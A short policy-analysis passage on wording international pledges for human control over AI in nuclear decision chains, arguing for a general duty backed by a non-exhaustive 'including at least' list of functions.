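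The most serious objection to exact wording is that it goes out of date. A list of functions written in 2015 would probably have left out a language model that summarizes evidence for a president, and officials could have treated anything missing from the list as permitted. RSIS expects that defining control and oversight will take sustained negotiation, during which the technology will keep changing. Drafters have long handled this problem by stating a general duty and adding examples that do not limit it, as the Assembly did with systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence". A pledge could require human control over every step that could mislead the leader or release a weapon, "including at least" the functions on the list. Governments could then argue only about whether the pledge covered functions not on the list.
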